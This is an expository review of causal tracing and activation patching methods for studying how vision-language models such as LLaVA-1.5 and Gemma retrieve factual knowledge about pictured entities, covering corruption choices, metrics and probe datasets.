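# Causal Tracing of Knowledge Retrieval in Vision-Language Models: Methods, Probe Datasets and Findings

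## How a vision-language model answers a question about a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text as output. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and ask about things they have seen. Some of their questions ask for facts that aren't in the picture. For example, a traveller might photograph a tower and ask when it opened. Unless the prompt supplies the date, the model can draw it only from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. Causal tracing is a method for finding the parts of a network that retrieve this knowledge. An experimenter alters the network's internal states while it answers and measures how the answer changes. Researchers first used the method on text-only language models, and adding an image to the input complicates it.

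A vision-language model (VLM) might be shown a photograph of the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, and asked, "Which city is this building in?" The tower has become a standard example in this field. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had a text-only model complete the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown". In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) gave a VLM a picture and asked it almost exactly the question above.

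### Through an adapter model, step by step

The most common way to build a VLM is to connect an existing image encoder to a language model already trained on text, using a small network called the projector. The result is called an adapter model, and the language model inside it is its text backbone. LLaVA-1.5, an adapter model described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), is weak by the standards of late 2026, but it has few parts, all open to inspection, and tracing studies still use it often.

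The model's image encoder is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP takes in the photograph as a square of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid, giving the 576 patches that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports for this model. Each patch becomes a vector, a list of numbers. One patch might cover part of the tower's saucer and another a bit of sky, but the encoder's layers pass information between patches, so each vector ends up reflecting the rest of the scene as well.

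The projector converts each of these vectors into a visual token, a vector of the same length as those the text backbone uses for words. The first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this by multiplying by a single matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead. A visual token from the tower's roof need not resemble the vector for "Needle" or any other word. The number of visual tokens varies between models, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists settings from 70 to 1,120 per image for Google's model family.

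Meanwhile the question goes through a tokenizer, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The model places the question tokens after the visual tokens, and the whole row enters the text backbone, which applies the same weights to every position in it. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 the backbone is a stack of 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each layer adds two things to the state at each position. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

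$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m$ from its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). The attention block gives each position a weighted mixture of information from itself and from the positions before it; several attention heads compute such mixtures in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP block is a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time. It takes the current state there and returns an addition to it, and many researchers regard it as a kind of lookup table, in which particular inputs trigger stored outputs.

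Only attention moves information between positions, so information about the tower in the visual tokens can affect the answer only through attention. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the picture comes before the question, so the visual tokens cannot draw on the question's words. The text backbone therefore builds the same representation of the photograph whether someone asks about the city, the architect or the weather.

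The model predicts the answer at the last token of the prompt. After the final layer, it converts that token's state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a successful run, "Seattle", or the first piece of it, has the highest probability. The model appends that token to the row and repeats the process for the next one.

The text backbone was trained on an enormous amount of text before it was given any images. Liu and colleagues then used 558,000 image-text pairs to align the projector with the backbone and 665,000 further examples to teach the combined model to follow instructions about images. The two stages together took about 26 hours on eight graphics processors. Very little of what such a model knows about Seattle can have come from those 26 hours, because it learned the facts earlier, from sentences that named their subjects.

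### Other ways to take in a picture

A cross-attention model keeps the visual vectors out of the token sequence. Instead, the text backbone has extra attention layers through which the question tokens draw information from the image encoder's output. Meta built its Llama 3 vision models this way, partly because the design guarantees that adding vision does not affect performance on text-only tasks, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) point out a drawback in *CASA*: the backbone does not update the image vectors, whereas in an adapter model every layer does. The backbone of a cross-attention model therefore has no image positions whose states an experimenter could alter. Most recent leading models insert visual tokens instead, although the same researchers found cross-attention only a few points behind on most benchmarks when they trained both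 designs in the same way.

A native model learns from images and text together from the start. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of up to 3.5 billion parameters on a fixed total amount of data, adding images either from the start or after a text-only phase. Adding images early preserved the models' performance on text, while adding them late gave a lower error on image captions, though that advantage shrank as the models grew. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is weak evidence of how well the models retrieve a particular fact.

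A natively trained model can still have an image encoder. Gemma 3, which Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) class as native in *Too Late to Recall*, has one, and so do most sizes of Gemma 4. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder and instead receives squares of 48 by 48 raw pixels through a single matrix. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that roughly the first 12 of its 48 layers act as the encoder. In those layers, changing the accompanying text hardly changed the representation of an image. After them, image and text information began to mix.

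This makes it risky to compare layer numbers across designs. An image of the Space Needle has already passed through all of CLIP when it reaches layer 1 of LLaVA-1.5's text backbone, whereas layer 1 of the encoder-free Gemma receives pixels. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, compared three adapter models with three native ones and found that visual representations stay close to their starting form through the shallow layers of the adapter models but change early in the native ones. They interpret the early change as vision and language adapting to each other. The Gemma result suggests that part of the change is simply the early layers encoding the image. The two studies used different models, so the question remains open, and Zhu and Wu acknowledge that the two kinds of model differ in too many respects for a fully controlled comparison.

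### Recognising, knowing and connecting

To answer "Seattle" for the right reasons, a VLM has to recognise the entity in question as the Space Needle, hold in its weights the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and connect the two. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, describe the task as two hops, now usually called entity recognition and factual recall. This description makes it easy to overlook the connection between the hops, and a model can manage each one separately and still fail. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, give the example of a LLaVA model that could recall a fact about Stonehenge when the question named the monument, but not when it had only the photograph. They call this a linking failure, and it is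 common enough that VLMs as a group recall less about entities shown in images than about entities named in text.

A wrong answer does not show which requirement the model failed to meet, so researchers ask follow-up questions. In the tower example, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, would ask the model whether the building in the image is the Space Needle, then whether it is each of three other buildings. If the model answers yes to the right name and no to the rest, they count the building as recognised. If the model recognises the building but gets its city wrong, they ask again with the building's name in the question. A correct answer now means that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it using the picture alone, while a second wrong answer means that the fact was probably missing. In one of their cases, a model placed an insect on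 the East Coast of North America, then confirmed that it was a pale tussock moth, a species native to Europe and Asia.

The strictness of the recognition test affects the diagnosis. Cohen and colleagues require the model to produce the name unprompted. In the yes-or-no test, the model is given the name and only has to confirm it. This is presumably easier, so the test may count some entities as recognized that the model could not have named, and the resulting errors would then be attributed to recall. Vo and colleagues present their categories as outcomes of particular tests and warn against treating them as proof of cause.

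A correct answer may come from other clues in the picture rather than from stored knowledge about its subject. Cohen and colleagues noticed that a model could correctly name an athlete's native language because the photograph showed a French national team shirt. Similarly, a Seattle street sign beneath the tower would let the model answer our question without any stored knowledge about the Space Needle.

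### What researchers had found in text-only models

Causal tracing in VLMs builds on earlier work on how text-only language models recall facts. Meng and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 factual statements, they scrambled the subject's name, restored one undamaged internal state at a time, and measured how far the probability of the original answer recovered. Scrambling lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the MLP blocks, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

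This position makes sense because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of "Needle" is the first place where the model has the whole name. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers add stored properties of the subject once the name is complete, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP block so that the model would associate the Space Needle with Paris, and edits of this kind worked.

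In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how a fact about a subject reaches the answer. They blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. In their account, early MLP blocks first enrich the last token of the subject's name with many associations. For "Iron Man", the state at that token pointed to words such as Marvel, Stark and armor. Information about the relation (what the prompt asks about the subject) then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the relevant attribute from the enriched subject token. Cancelling the early MLP blocks cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than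 30%. Blocking attention from the prompt's last token to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

The two accounts agree on where the lookup begins but differ on where the facts are stored. Geva and colleagues also found subject-attribute pairs encoded in the attention heads. They were partly motivated by a study by Peter Hase and others, which showed that researchers can change a fact by editing layers other than those where tracing appears to locate it. Restoring a state can therefore recover an answer even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

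The pattern also does not hold for every language model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing across 17 models. They confirmed the importance of early MLP blocks in the GPT and LLaMA families, but found that attention in the earliest layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. They used only 100 facts per model, and one of their checks reproduced the result only after they switched to a stronger intervention. Still, Qwen models are the text backbone of a widely used line of VLMs, so the older account may be the wrong baseline for those VLMs.

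### A question with no name in it

In all of this work, the prompt contained the subject's name. When a photograph replaces the name, the text refers only to "this building", which could mean any building. The text therefore has no final name token, such as the last piece of "Needle", at which an early MLP block could retrieve facts about the subject.

When the question does not name the tower, another token has to take the name's place. The visual tokens might do this. In the enrichment stage that Geva and colleagues describe, the model gathers associations of every kind before it settles on one, so this stage does not depend on the question. In principle, a visual token could therefore go through it even though it cannot attend to the words that follow. But the tower's identity would have to be present in the visual token early, in a form that the MLP blocks respond to, and those blocks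 learned their responses from text. The word "building" could also take the name's place, once attention has brought it enough information from the image.

Whether a VLM can recall a fact about a pictured object may depend on how early it recognizes the object, because a model runs through its layers once, in order, for each token it produces. Venhoff and colleagues give the example of a photograph of the Perito Moreno glacier, which they say the VLM identifies only in its middle layers. By then the early MLP blocks, which would have supplied "Argentina" in the text-only model, have already run, so the model can retrieve the fact only from later layers.

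## How causal tracing works when part of the input is an image

Causal tracing can help narrow down whether a model recognised a glacier in an image in its early or middle layers, which the model's answer alone cannot show. An experimenter damages the input, then restores a single internal state. If this brings back the original answer, the model may have recognised the glacier at that location when it processed the undamaged input.

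In a text-only model, the experimenter damages a handful of word tokens. A VLM also has hundreds of visual tokens, and the experimenter can damage either those or the words that refer to them. This choice limits what a trace can find and explains some of the disagreement between published results.

### Three runs of the same model

In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", records its answer $O$ ("Seattle") with the probability $P_{\text{clean}}(O)$, and saves the internal states. In the corrupted run, the model receives an altered input, and the experimenter records the probability of the same answer, $P_{\text{corrupted}}(O)$, which should now be low. The restored run uses the altered input again, but the experimenter overwrites the model's state at one chosen place with the state saved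 from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual and produce $P_{\text{restored}}(O)$.

The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(O) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(O)$$

Meng and colleagues call the whole drop from the clean run to the corrupted run the total effect. Dividing by it gives the normalised indirect effect, which is 0 when the restoration does nothing and 1 when it recovers everything:

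$$\text{IE}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}}(O) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(O)}{P_{\text{clean}}(O) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(O)}$$

In an invented example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run. Restoring the state at the word "building" in layer 12 raises the probability to 0.45. The indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The corruption had lowered the probability by 0.75, so the normalised effect is 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53.

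Normalising makes effects comparable across questions. If the clean probability had been only 0.45, the same effect of 0.40 would have been a complete recovery. But the ratio becomes unstable when the corruption barely lowers the probability. With a clean probability of 0.80, a corrupted one of 0.78 and a restored one of 0.74, the normalised effect is −2, although restoration changed the probability by only 0.04. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced the image encoders of several VLMs and noted that their normalised effects could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For the small model SmolVLM, even the highest-scoring tokens averaged −0.49 under one type of corruption, though this result comes from a single run.

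Many researchers instead measure logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, which is the score of the original answer minus the score of a rival such as "Toronto". A probability cannot fall below zero, so if the corrupted run has already brought the probability of "Seattle" close to zero, a component that lowers it further will look inactive. The logit difference still shows the effect. However, someone has to choose the rival, and not every corruption suggests one.

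Whichever measure they use, experimenters trace the model's own answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs whether certain objects were in a picture and scored every run against the correct answer. One group of components had a positive average effect when the model was right and a negative one when it wrongly reported an object. The sign flipped because restoring clean states brought back the model's original answer, including its mistakes. Most tracing studies avoid this by keeping only questions the model answers correctly in the clean run, so they describe successful retrieval and provide little direct evidence about linking failures, in which the model answers wrongly even in the clean run.

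### Layers, positions and windows

A full trace needs one restored run for every combination of layer and token position. LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers and uses 576 visual tokens per image, so tracing one image with a 12-token question would take 18,816 restored runs. To save time, researchers often restore groups of positions together, such as all the visual tokens or the whole question.

Researchers also have to choose what to restore at each token position and layer. The complete state at layer 10 includes what earlier layers added at that position, so a large effect from restoring it does not show that layer 10 contributed anything. Restoring the output of layer 10's MLP block puts back only what that block added.

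Meng and colleagues ran a further check on their text-only model. They restored a complete state at the last token of the subject's name, but froze the outputs of the later MLP blocks at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states had evidently mattered because of how the MLP blocks above processed them. Freezing the attention blocks instead produced no such change. This is better evidence for the role of MLP blocks than the original grid, which shows only where a restoration helps.

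Restoring a single layer often has too little effect to recover the answer, so many researchers restore several adjacent layers at once and slide this window up the network. Zhang and Nanda used windows of five MLP layers for most of their factual-recall tests, and Basu and colleagues used windows of three for their main results on VLMs. Researchers can then attribute an effect only to the window as a whole. If only layer 10 matters, every five-layer window from layers 6–10 to layers 10–14 will show an effect, so one active layer will look like a broad region.

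Adding up the effects of individual layers doesn't give the effect of the window they form. To use invented numbers again, two layers might each recover 0.02 of the probability alone but 0.30 together, because the upper layer depends on the lower layer's output. A layer-by-layer trace would miss both. Zhang and Nanda found that sliding windows gave sharper peaks than the summed effects of individual layers. When components carry the same information, however, their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In their hallucination study, Liu and colleagues restored groups of components together and found that the joint effect averaged 32% of that sum and never exceeded 69% in any model or group. The components in their groups were scattered through the network rather than adjacent, but the same reasoning applies to windows.

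This makes window sizes hard to compare between models. Basu and colleagues treat the need for a larger window as a sign that a model draws on more of its parametric memory. It could equally mean that the corruption was more destructive, or that the model spreads the same computation over more layers.

### Bringing an answer back and taking it away

Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back, given everything the corruption left intact. To test whether a state is necessary, the experimenter puts a corrupted state into a clean run. If the answer disappears, the model needed that state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these interventions denoising and noising, and generally recommend them over methods that delete a component.

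The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model has copied the tower's identity both to the word "building" and to the last token of the prompt. Restoring either copy could bring back "Seattle", yet corrupting only one might do no harm, because the other remains. Now suppose the model needs the tower's identity from one state and the request for a city from another, and the corruption damaged both. Restoring only one would achieve nothing, although the model could not answer without it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers who restore a set of components, see the output change and then describe that set as *the* mechanism. Other sets might do the same job, and the model might use one of them if the first were missing.

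Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, measured this disagreement in seven VLMs. They blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs until the model began to answer wrongly, then restored the clean states of all the visual tokens at one layer after another. In LLaVA-1.5, this repaired nearly every answer in the early layers, but the success rate fell below half its initial value at about layer 10. By that depth, the question tokens had already taken in information from the degraded image, so restoring the visual tokens came too late.

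They also ran the test in reverse, inserting degraded visual tokens into a clean run. From about layer 8.7, LLaVA-1.5 kept at least half of its answers despite the insertion, after adjusting for those it could give without the image. Between layers 8.7 and 10.0, then, restoring the visual tokens was sufficient to recover the answer, but they were no longer necessary, since the model often kept its answer when they were degraded. In the encoder-free Gemma 4, this band was 4.4 layers wide.

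Bhutani and colleagues point out that the reverse test, which puts degraded visual-token states into a clean run, is identical to restoring the clean text tokens in a degraded run. Both produce the same mixture of degraded states at the visual tokens and clean states at the text tokens, so the later layers compute the same result. If all the positions at a layer are divided into two groups, a necessity test on one group is therefore also a sufficiency test on the other, and the two results are not independent evidence.

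### Other tools for looking inside

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used on text-only models, blocks the connections between chosen positions without changing the states. Because it removes something from a clean run, it tests whether the model needs a given route. Bhutani and colleagues blocked all attention from text tokens to visual tokens from a given layer upwards. In LLaVA-1.5, half of the answers that depended on the image survived when the block began at about layer 10.1, very close to the layer where restoring the visual tokens stopped working. In Gemma 4, the equivalent layers were 22.3 and 26.4 on one benchmark, but the uncertainty was too great to establish a real gap. On another benchmark, they nearly coincided.

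Attribution patching estimates indirect effects without running all the restorations. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output measure $M$ changes as each number in a state changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted states gives a first-order estimate of what a restoration would do:

$$\text{IE}(h) \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

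If a state had two numbers that differed between the runs by 0.5 and −0.2, with gradients of 0.6 and 0.1, the estimate would be 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. One backward pass gives the gradients for every state. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the state, so it gets less reliable as the clean and corrupted states differ more.

Venhoff and colleagues used this method to compare VLMs with their text backbones on 100 correctly answered questions per model. They took the absolute value of each score, which shows how much a component influenced the output but not whether it helped or hurt the answer. Bhutani and colleagues kept the sign, used the scores to rank visual tokens, and then checked the ranking by actually restoring tokens. In the image encoders of four models, restoring the top 12 to 23 tokens recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens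 in random order required four to fifteen times as many to reach the same level. Ranking by the size of the gradient alone worked slightly better for one model and clearly better for another.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states, such as which landmark is in the picture. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final normalisation and output step to a state from an earlier layer to show which words that state would favour if the network stopped there. Both methods only read the states, so they can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. In the first five models that Bhutani and colleagues tested, probes and the logit lens could still read the answer in layers past the point where restoring the visual tokens stopped repairing it.

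The logit lens also works better on some architectures than others. Liu and colleagues used it to check the component groups they had found by patching, and it supported their grouping in four of five models. The exception was Llama 3.2 Vision, a cross-attention model. They suggest that the extra layers this model uses to draw on the image interrupt the steady layer-to-layer progression that the lens relies on.

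### Noise on the visual tokens

A state that is identical in the clean and corrupted runs has an indirect effect of zero, however much the model depends on it, because copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. Interpreting a trace therefore requires knowing which information the corruption removed and which it left in both runs.

In their text-only experiments, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) first adapted the method to a VLM in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used BLIP, a cross-attention model in which one network processes the question with access to the image and a second generates the answer. They multiplied all 577 image vectors by random noise, then restored states in both text networks.

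The researchers tried noise strengths from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5. They wanted noise strong enough to cause damage but weak enough that the restorations could still repair it. The average effect did not always fall steadily as the noise grew, and they could not explain why.

Palit and colleagues found effects almost entirely in the last of the question network's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer network. They suggested that either the image plays no part until the end or the last layers override a weaker influence from earlier ones. The second could happen because BLIP's question network takes in the image repeatedly, so after a restoration in layer 3, later layers receive the noisy image again and may undo the repair. A restoration in the last layer cannot be undone this way. Palit and colleagues used questions about colours, such as the colour of an animal in the picture,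 because BLIP answered those well, so this first causal trace of a VLM did not involve recalling facts.

For a factual question, adding noise to every visual token removes the tower's identity, along with its colour, the skyline behind it and any sign that the picture was taken outdoors. Restoring a state that carries any of this information could therefore help recover the answer "Seattle". The noise also gives the text backbone vectors unlike those in its training.

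Basu and colleagues added noise to both the visual tokens and the words that referred to the picture in adapter models, and found no causal sites, even with a window of ten layers. They attribute this to the amount of noise. A text-only trace usually adds noise to fewer than five tokens, whereas LLaVA has 576 visual tokens, so restoring a single position leaves nearly all of the noise in place.

Other researchers have since found clear effects with noise on visual tokens, so the null result does not hold in general. Differences in procedure could explain the conflicting results. Basu and colleagues restored one token position at a time and measured the probability of a specific answer, which may stay near zero unless a restoration repairs much of the damage. Liu and colleagues identified each component only by its layer and type, without a token position, and measured the logit difference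 between "yes" and "no", which reflects small changes in either direction. They found between 26 and 48 components per model whose effects differed reliably between correct and hallucinated answers.

Researchers do not agree on how strong the noise should be. Liu and colleagues set it to three times the standard deviation of the clean visual tokens for all five of their models, which came from four families. They checked that this lowered every model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to about 50%, the level of guessing. Venhoff and colleagues instead adjusted the strength for each model, aiming for a KL divergence near 2 between the clean and corrupted outputs. KL divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If a model was certain of its answer in the clean run, a divergence of 2 (in natural logarithms) would mean that it gave that answer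 a probability of about 0.14 in the corrupted run.

The multipliers that met this target differed widely. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed noise of only one standard deviation, and at three or more the calculation failed to return a number. LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-MORE and Gemma 3 needed two, and Qwen2.5-VL needed six. A multiplier of three for every model would have been too strong for LLaVA-1.5-7B and half of what Qwen2.5-VL needed. Liu and colleagues tested other versions of these model families, so these results do not show that their noise was wrong for those models, but they do suggest that the same multiplier can do very different amounts of damage in different models.

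It seems better to compare models when the corruption changes their outputs by the same amount, since a difference between their traces is then less likely to come from one model having been disrupted more. Models with the same KL divergence may still have lost different information. One might no longer be able to identify the tower in the image, while another might have stopped processing the image normally.

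Zhang and Nanda found signs of this second kind of damage in text-only models. They compared noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while token replacement produced hardly any peak there. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high. This complicates the earlier text-only baseline, because Meng and colleagues used noise to locate their peak at layer 15.

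Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak under noise is an illusion, and token replacement gave the sharper result in some arithmetic tasks. Their best evidence against noise comes from GPT-2 small, which has an attention head in its first layer that helps to detect a repeated name. Under noise, the trace marked this head as harmful, but the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, so the noise seemed to have broken the component they were trying to study. Weak noise can also be a problem. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes still produce the right answer, which leaves nothing for a trace to restore.

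### Degrading, swapping and editing the picture

Researchers can also corrupt the photograph before it reaches the image encoder. Blur removes fine detail but keeps the overall shape and colours, so a model might still recognise the Space Needle by its outline but be unable to read a plaque or a street sign. The text backbone then receives the representation of a degraded photograph, which is closer to its training inputs than noisy vectors are.

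Bhutani and colleagues adjusted their degradations (blur, noise and low light) to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Across the three, the layer at which restoring the visual tokens stopped working varied by at most 1.4 layers within any one model. This consistency is reassuring, but the corruptions were similar, as all three degrade the pixels of the same photograph, and the intervention was coarse because it restored every visual token at once. Zhang and Nanda found their discrepancies with more finely targeted restorations.

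Kumar S and colleagues traced individual tokens in the image encoders of CLIP and several VLMs, and found larger differences between corruption methods. In LLaVA-1.5, the highest normalised effect averaged 0.95 when they corrupted the images with the noise process used to train image generators, and 0.64 when they blurred them. In a Qwen model, it averaged 0.54 with the noise and 0.80 with blurring. The results with the noise varied greatly from run to run.

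Their main finding was that the tokens with the largest effects often did not coincide with the object. For CLIP, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object was only 0.06. However, their overlap measure exaggerates the mismatch in individual cases. It divides the area shared by a patch and the box around the object by the combined area of both, so even a patch wholly inside a large box gets a low score. They describe one influential token with an overlap of 0.049 as poorly aligned, but a patch entirely inside a box twenty patches in size would score about the same. The highly ranked tokens with no overlap at all are more convincing, and they are consistent with how image encoders mix information between patches.

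Swapping in a different photograph removes more specific information. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, paired pictures that differed in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They designed this method, called semantic image pairs, as a visual counterpart to token replacement. The model had to choose between two options in the prompt, and the answer for the second picture served as the rival in the logit difference.

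On BLIP, the model Palit and colleagues had used, swapping pictures pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, while adding noise again pointed only to those in the last layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because studies of text-only models had repeatedly found that the middle layers mattered. That reason is weak if the question is whether VLMs retrieve facts in the same place as text-only models, because it assumes they do. A stronger argument is that they got very similar traces when they used an image generator to make the second picture by altering the first.

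For the Space Needle, a suitable replacement might be a photograph of the CN Tower in Toronto. Both pictures show a tall observation tower, so that information would be present in both runs and restoring it would have little effect. The trace would pick out the states that distinguish one tower from the other, which is closer to what a study of factual recall needs. But the photographs would also differ in their skylines, so a state that carried only information about the background could still help to restore "Seattle".

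In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) tried to avoid such side effects by editing only part of a picture. They had a language model propose a change to one object, attribute or relation in a question, for instance from "red" to "green". One tool then outlined the relevant region of the picture and another repainted it. The researchers checked the edits by hand and discarded about 10%, mostly because the tools had altered something else or failed to make the change.

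They also kept only cases in which the edit changed a correct answer into a wrong one. This guarantees an effect to trace, but it biases the sample towards properties the model identifies reliably. They scored each restoration by the logit of the correct answer alone, so a component that raised the logits of "yes" and "no" equally would count as important even though it left the choice between them unchanged.

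Their questions were simple yes-or-no questions about what was visible, and none required a fact from memory. If someone used the same method to repaint the Space Needle as another tower, the rest of Seattle would remain visible. A model that relied on the skyline would still answer "Seattle", and the filter would drop that case. Running both a local edit and a full swap on the same question could therefore help separate recognition of the tower from use of the clues around it.

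### Changing the words and keeping the picture

The remaining option is to keep the photograph and change the question. Golovanevsky and colleagues did this in a separate set of runs by replacing both answer options in the prompt with two incorrect ones from another question. The input still included the photograph of the puppy, but "puppy" was no longer one of the options. This kind of trace finds the states that select the right word from the options, a step that doesn't occur when the model must recall the answer without them.

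In an open question, an experimenter could change the fact requested about the building. Replacing "Which city is this building located in?" with a question about its opening year would remove the request for a city but keep the tower, the picture and the phrase "this building". Any effect would then come from states that carry the request, or from later states that combine it with the tower.

After noise failed, Basu and colleagues devised MultiModalCausalTrace, which replaces the phrase that refers to the picture (the visual constraint) with a name. For the Space Needle they changed "this building" to "Taj Mahal", and for a photograph of Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, they changed "This place" to "Paris city". The model can then answer from the text alone, so the probability of "Seattle" for the Space Needle should fall. With this corruption they found causal sites, mainly in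 the early layers.

The corrupted run keeps the photograph unchanged and replaces the instruction to consult it with a competing landmark. In these models the visual tokens cannot draw on the question that follows them, so their states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs at every layer, and restoring them has exactly zero effect. The method therefore cannot show whether the model recognised the tower within the visual tokens, or whether facts about it were already present there. It can find where the words "this building" come to stand for the Space Needle, because the states at those words differ between the runs.

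The effect of restoring the earliest layers at the replaced words is harder to interpret. The two runs begin with the same vectors everywhere except at those words, so putting the original word vectors back before the first layer would turn the corrupted run into the clean run. "Seattle" would return in full, but this would not show where the model stores the fact. Basu and colleagues used a weaker intervention, restoring the outputs of MLP and attention blocks. But the first blocks work on states that still consist largely of the word itself, so their clean outputs may partly restore the information that the question contained "this building". Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL for a related reason, since its first MLP block strongly affects the output whatever the task. An early peak under token replacement could therefore reflect retrieval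 of the fact, recovery of the question or a mixture of both.

Copying states position by position requires the original and altered questions to line up, so Zhang and Nanda choose replacements with the same number of tokens. The altered question also has to make sense, and Basu and colleagues checked that theirs did. Most importantly, someone has to mark exactly which words in each question refer to the picture, and ordinary datasets of questions about images don't include these marks.

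## Datasets built to probe knowledge retrieval

Marking the words that refer to the picture solves only part of the problem. If a model reads the answer "Seattle" from a street sign in the photograph, a trace will lead to the states that encode the sign's text, and the results won't show that the model read the answer instead of recalling it. The experimenter has to rule this out when choosing the questions.

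### Why an ordinary benchmark cannot serve

Visual question answering (VQA) benchmarks pair pictures with questions and reference answers. The largest contain more than a million questions, according to a comparison in *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs* (2026). *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) found that most such benchmarks concentrated on counting, visual attributes and object detection. "Are the blinds up or down?", an example from *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), is a reasonable question for studying how information travels from the picture to the answer, but it does not test recall, because the answer is visible and a guess would be right about half the time.

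Marino and colleagues built OK-VQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions, to test knowledge from outside the image. But a wrong answer could still come from a failure of recognition, recall or linking. Ashok and colleagues point out that it could also come from faulty reasoning or from several of these problems at once.

A little algebra shows how much a single score hides. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the entities in a benchmark, knows the requested fact for a share $k$ of those, and links the picture to the fact for a share $l$ of what remains. If it guesses correctly on a share $g$ of all the other questions, its score is

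$$\text{score} = rkl + (1 - rkl)\,g$$

With invented values of $r = 0.9$, $k = 0.6$, $l = 0.7$ and $g = 0.1$, the score is 0.44. A second model with $r = 0.6$ and $k = 0.9$ gets the same score, although it knows more facts and recognises fewer entities. So does a third model that recognises every entity and knows every fact but links only 38% of them. Linking is the main weakness only in the third model, and the benchmark score doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

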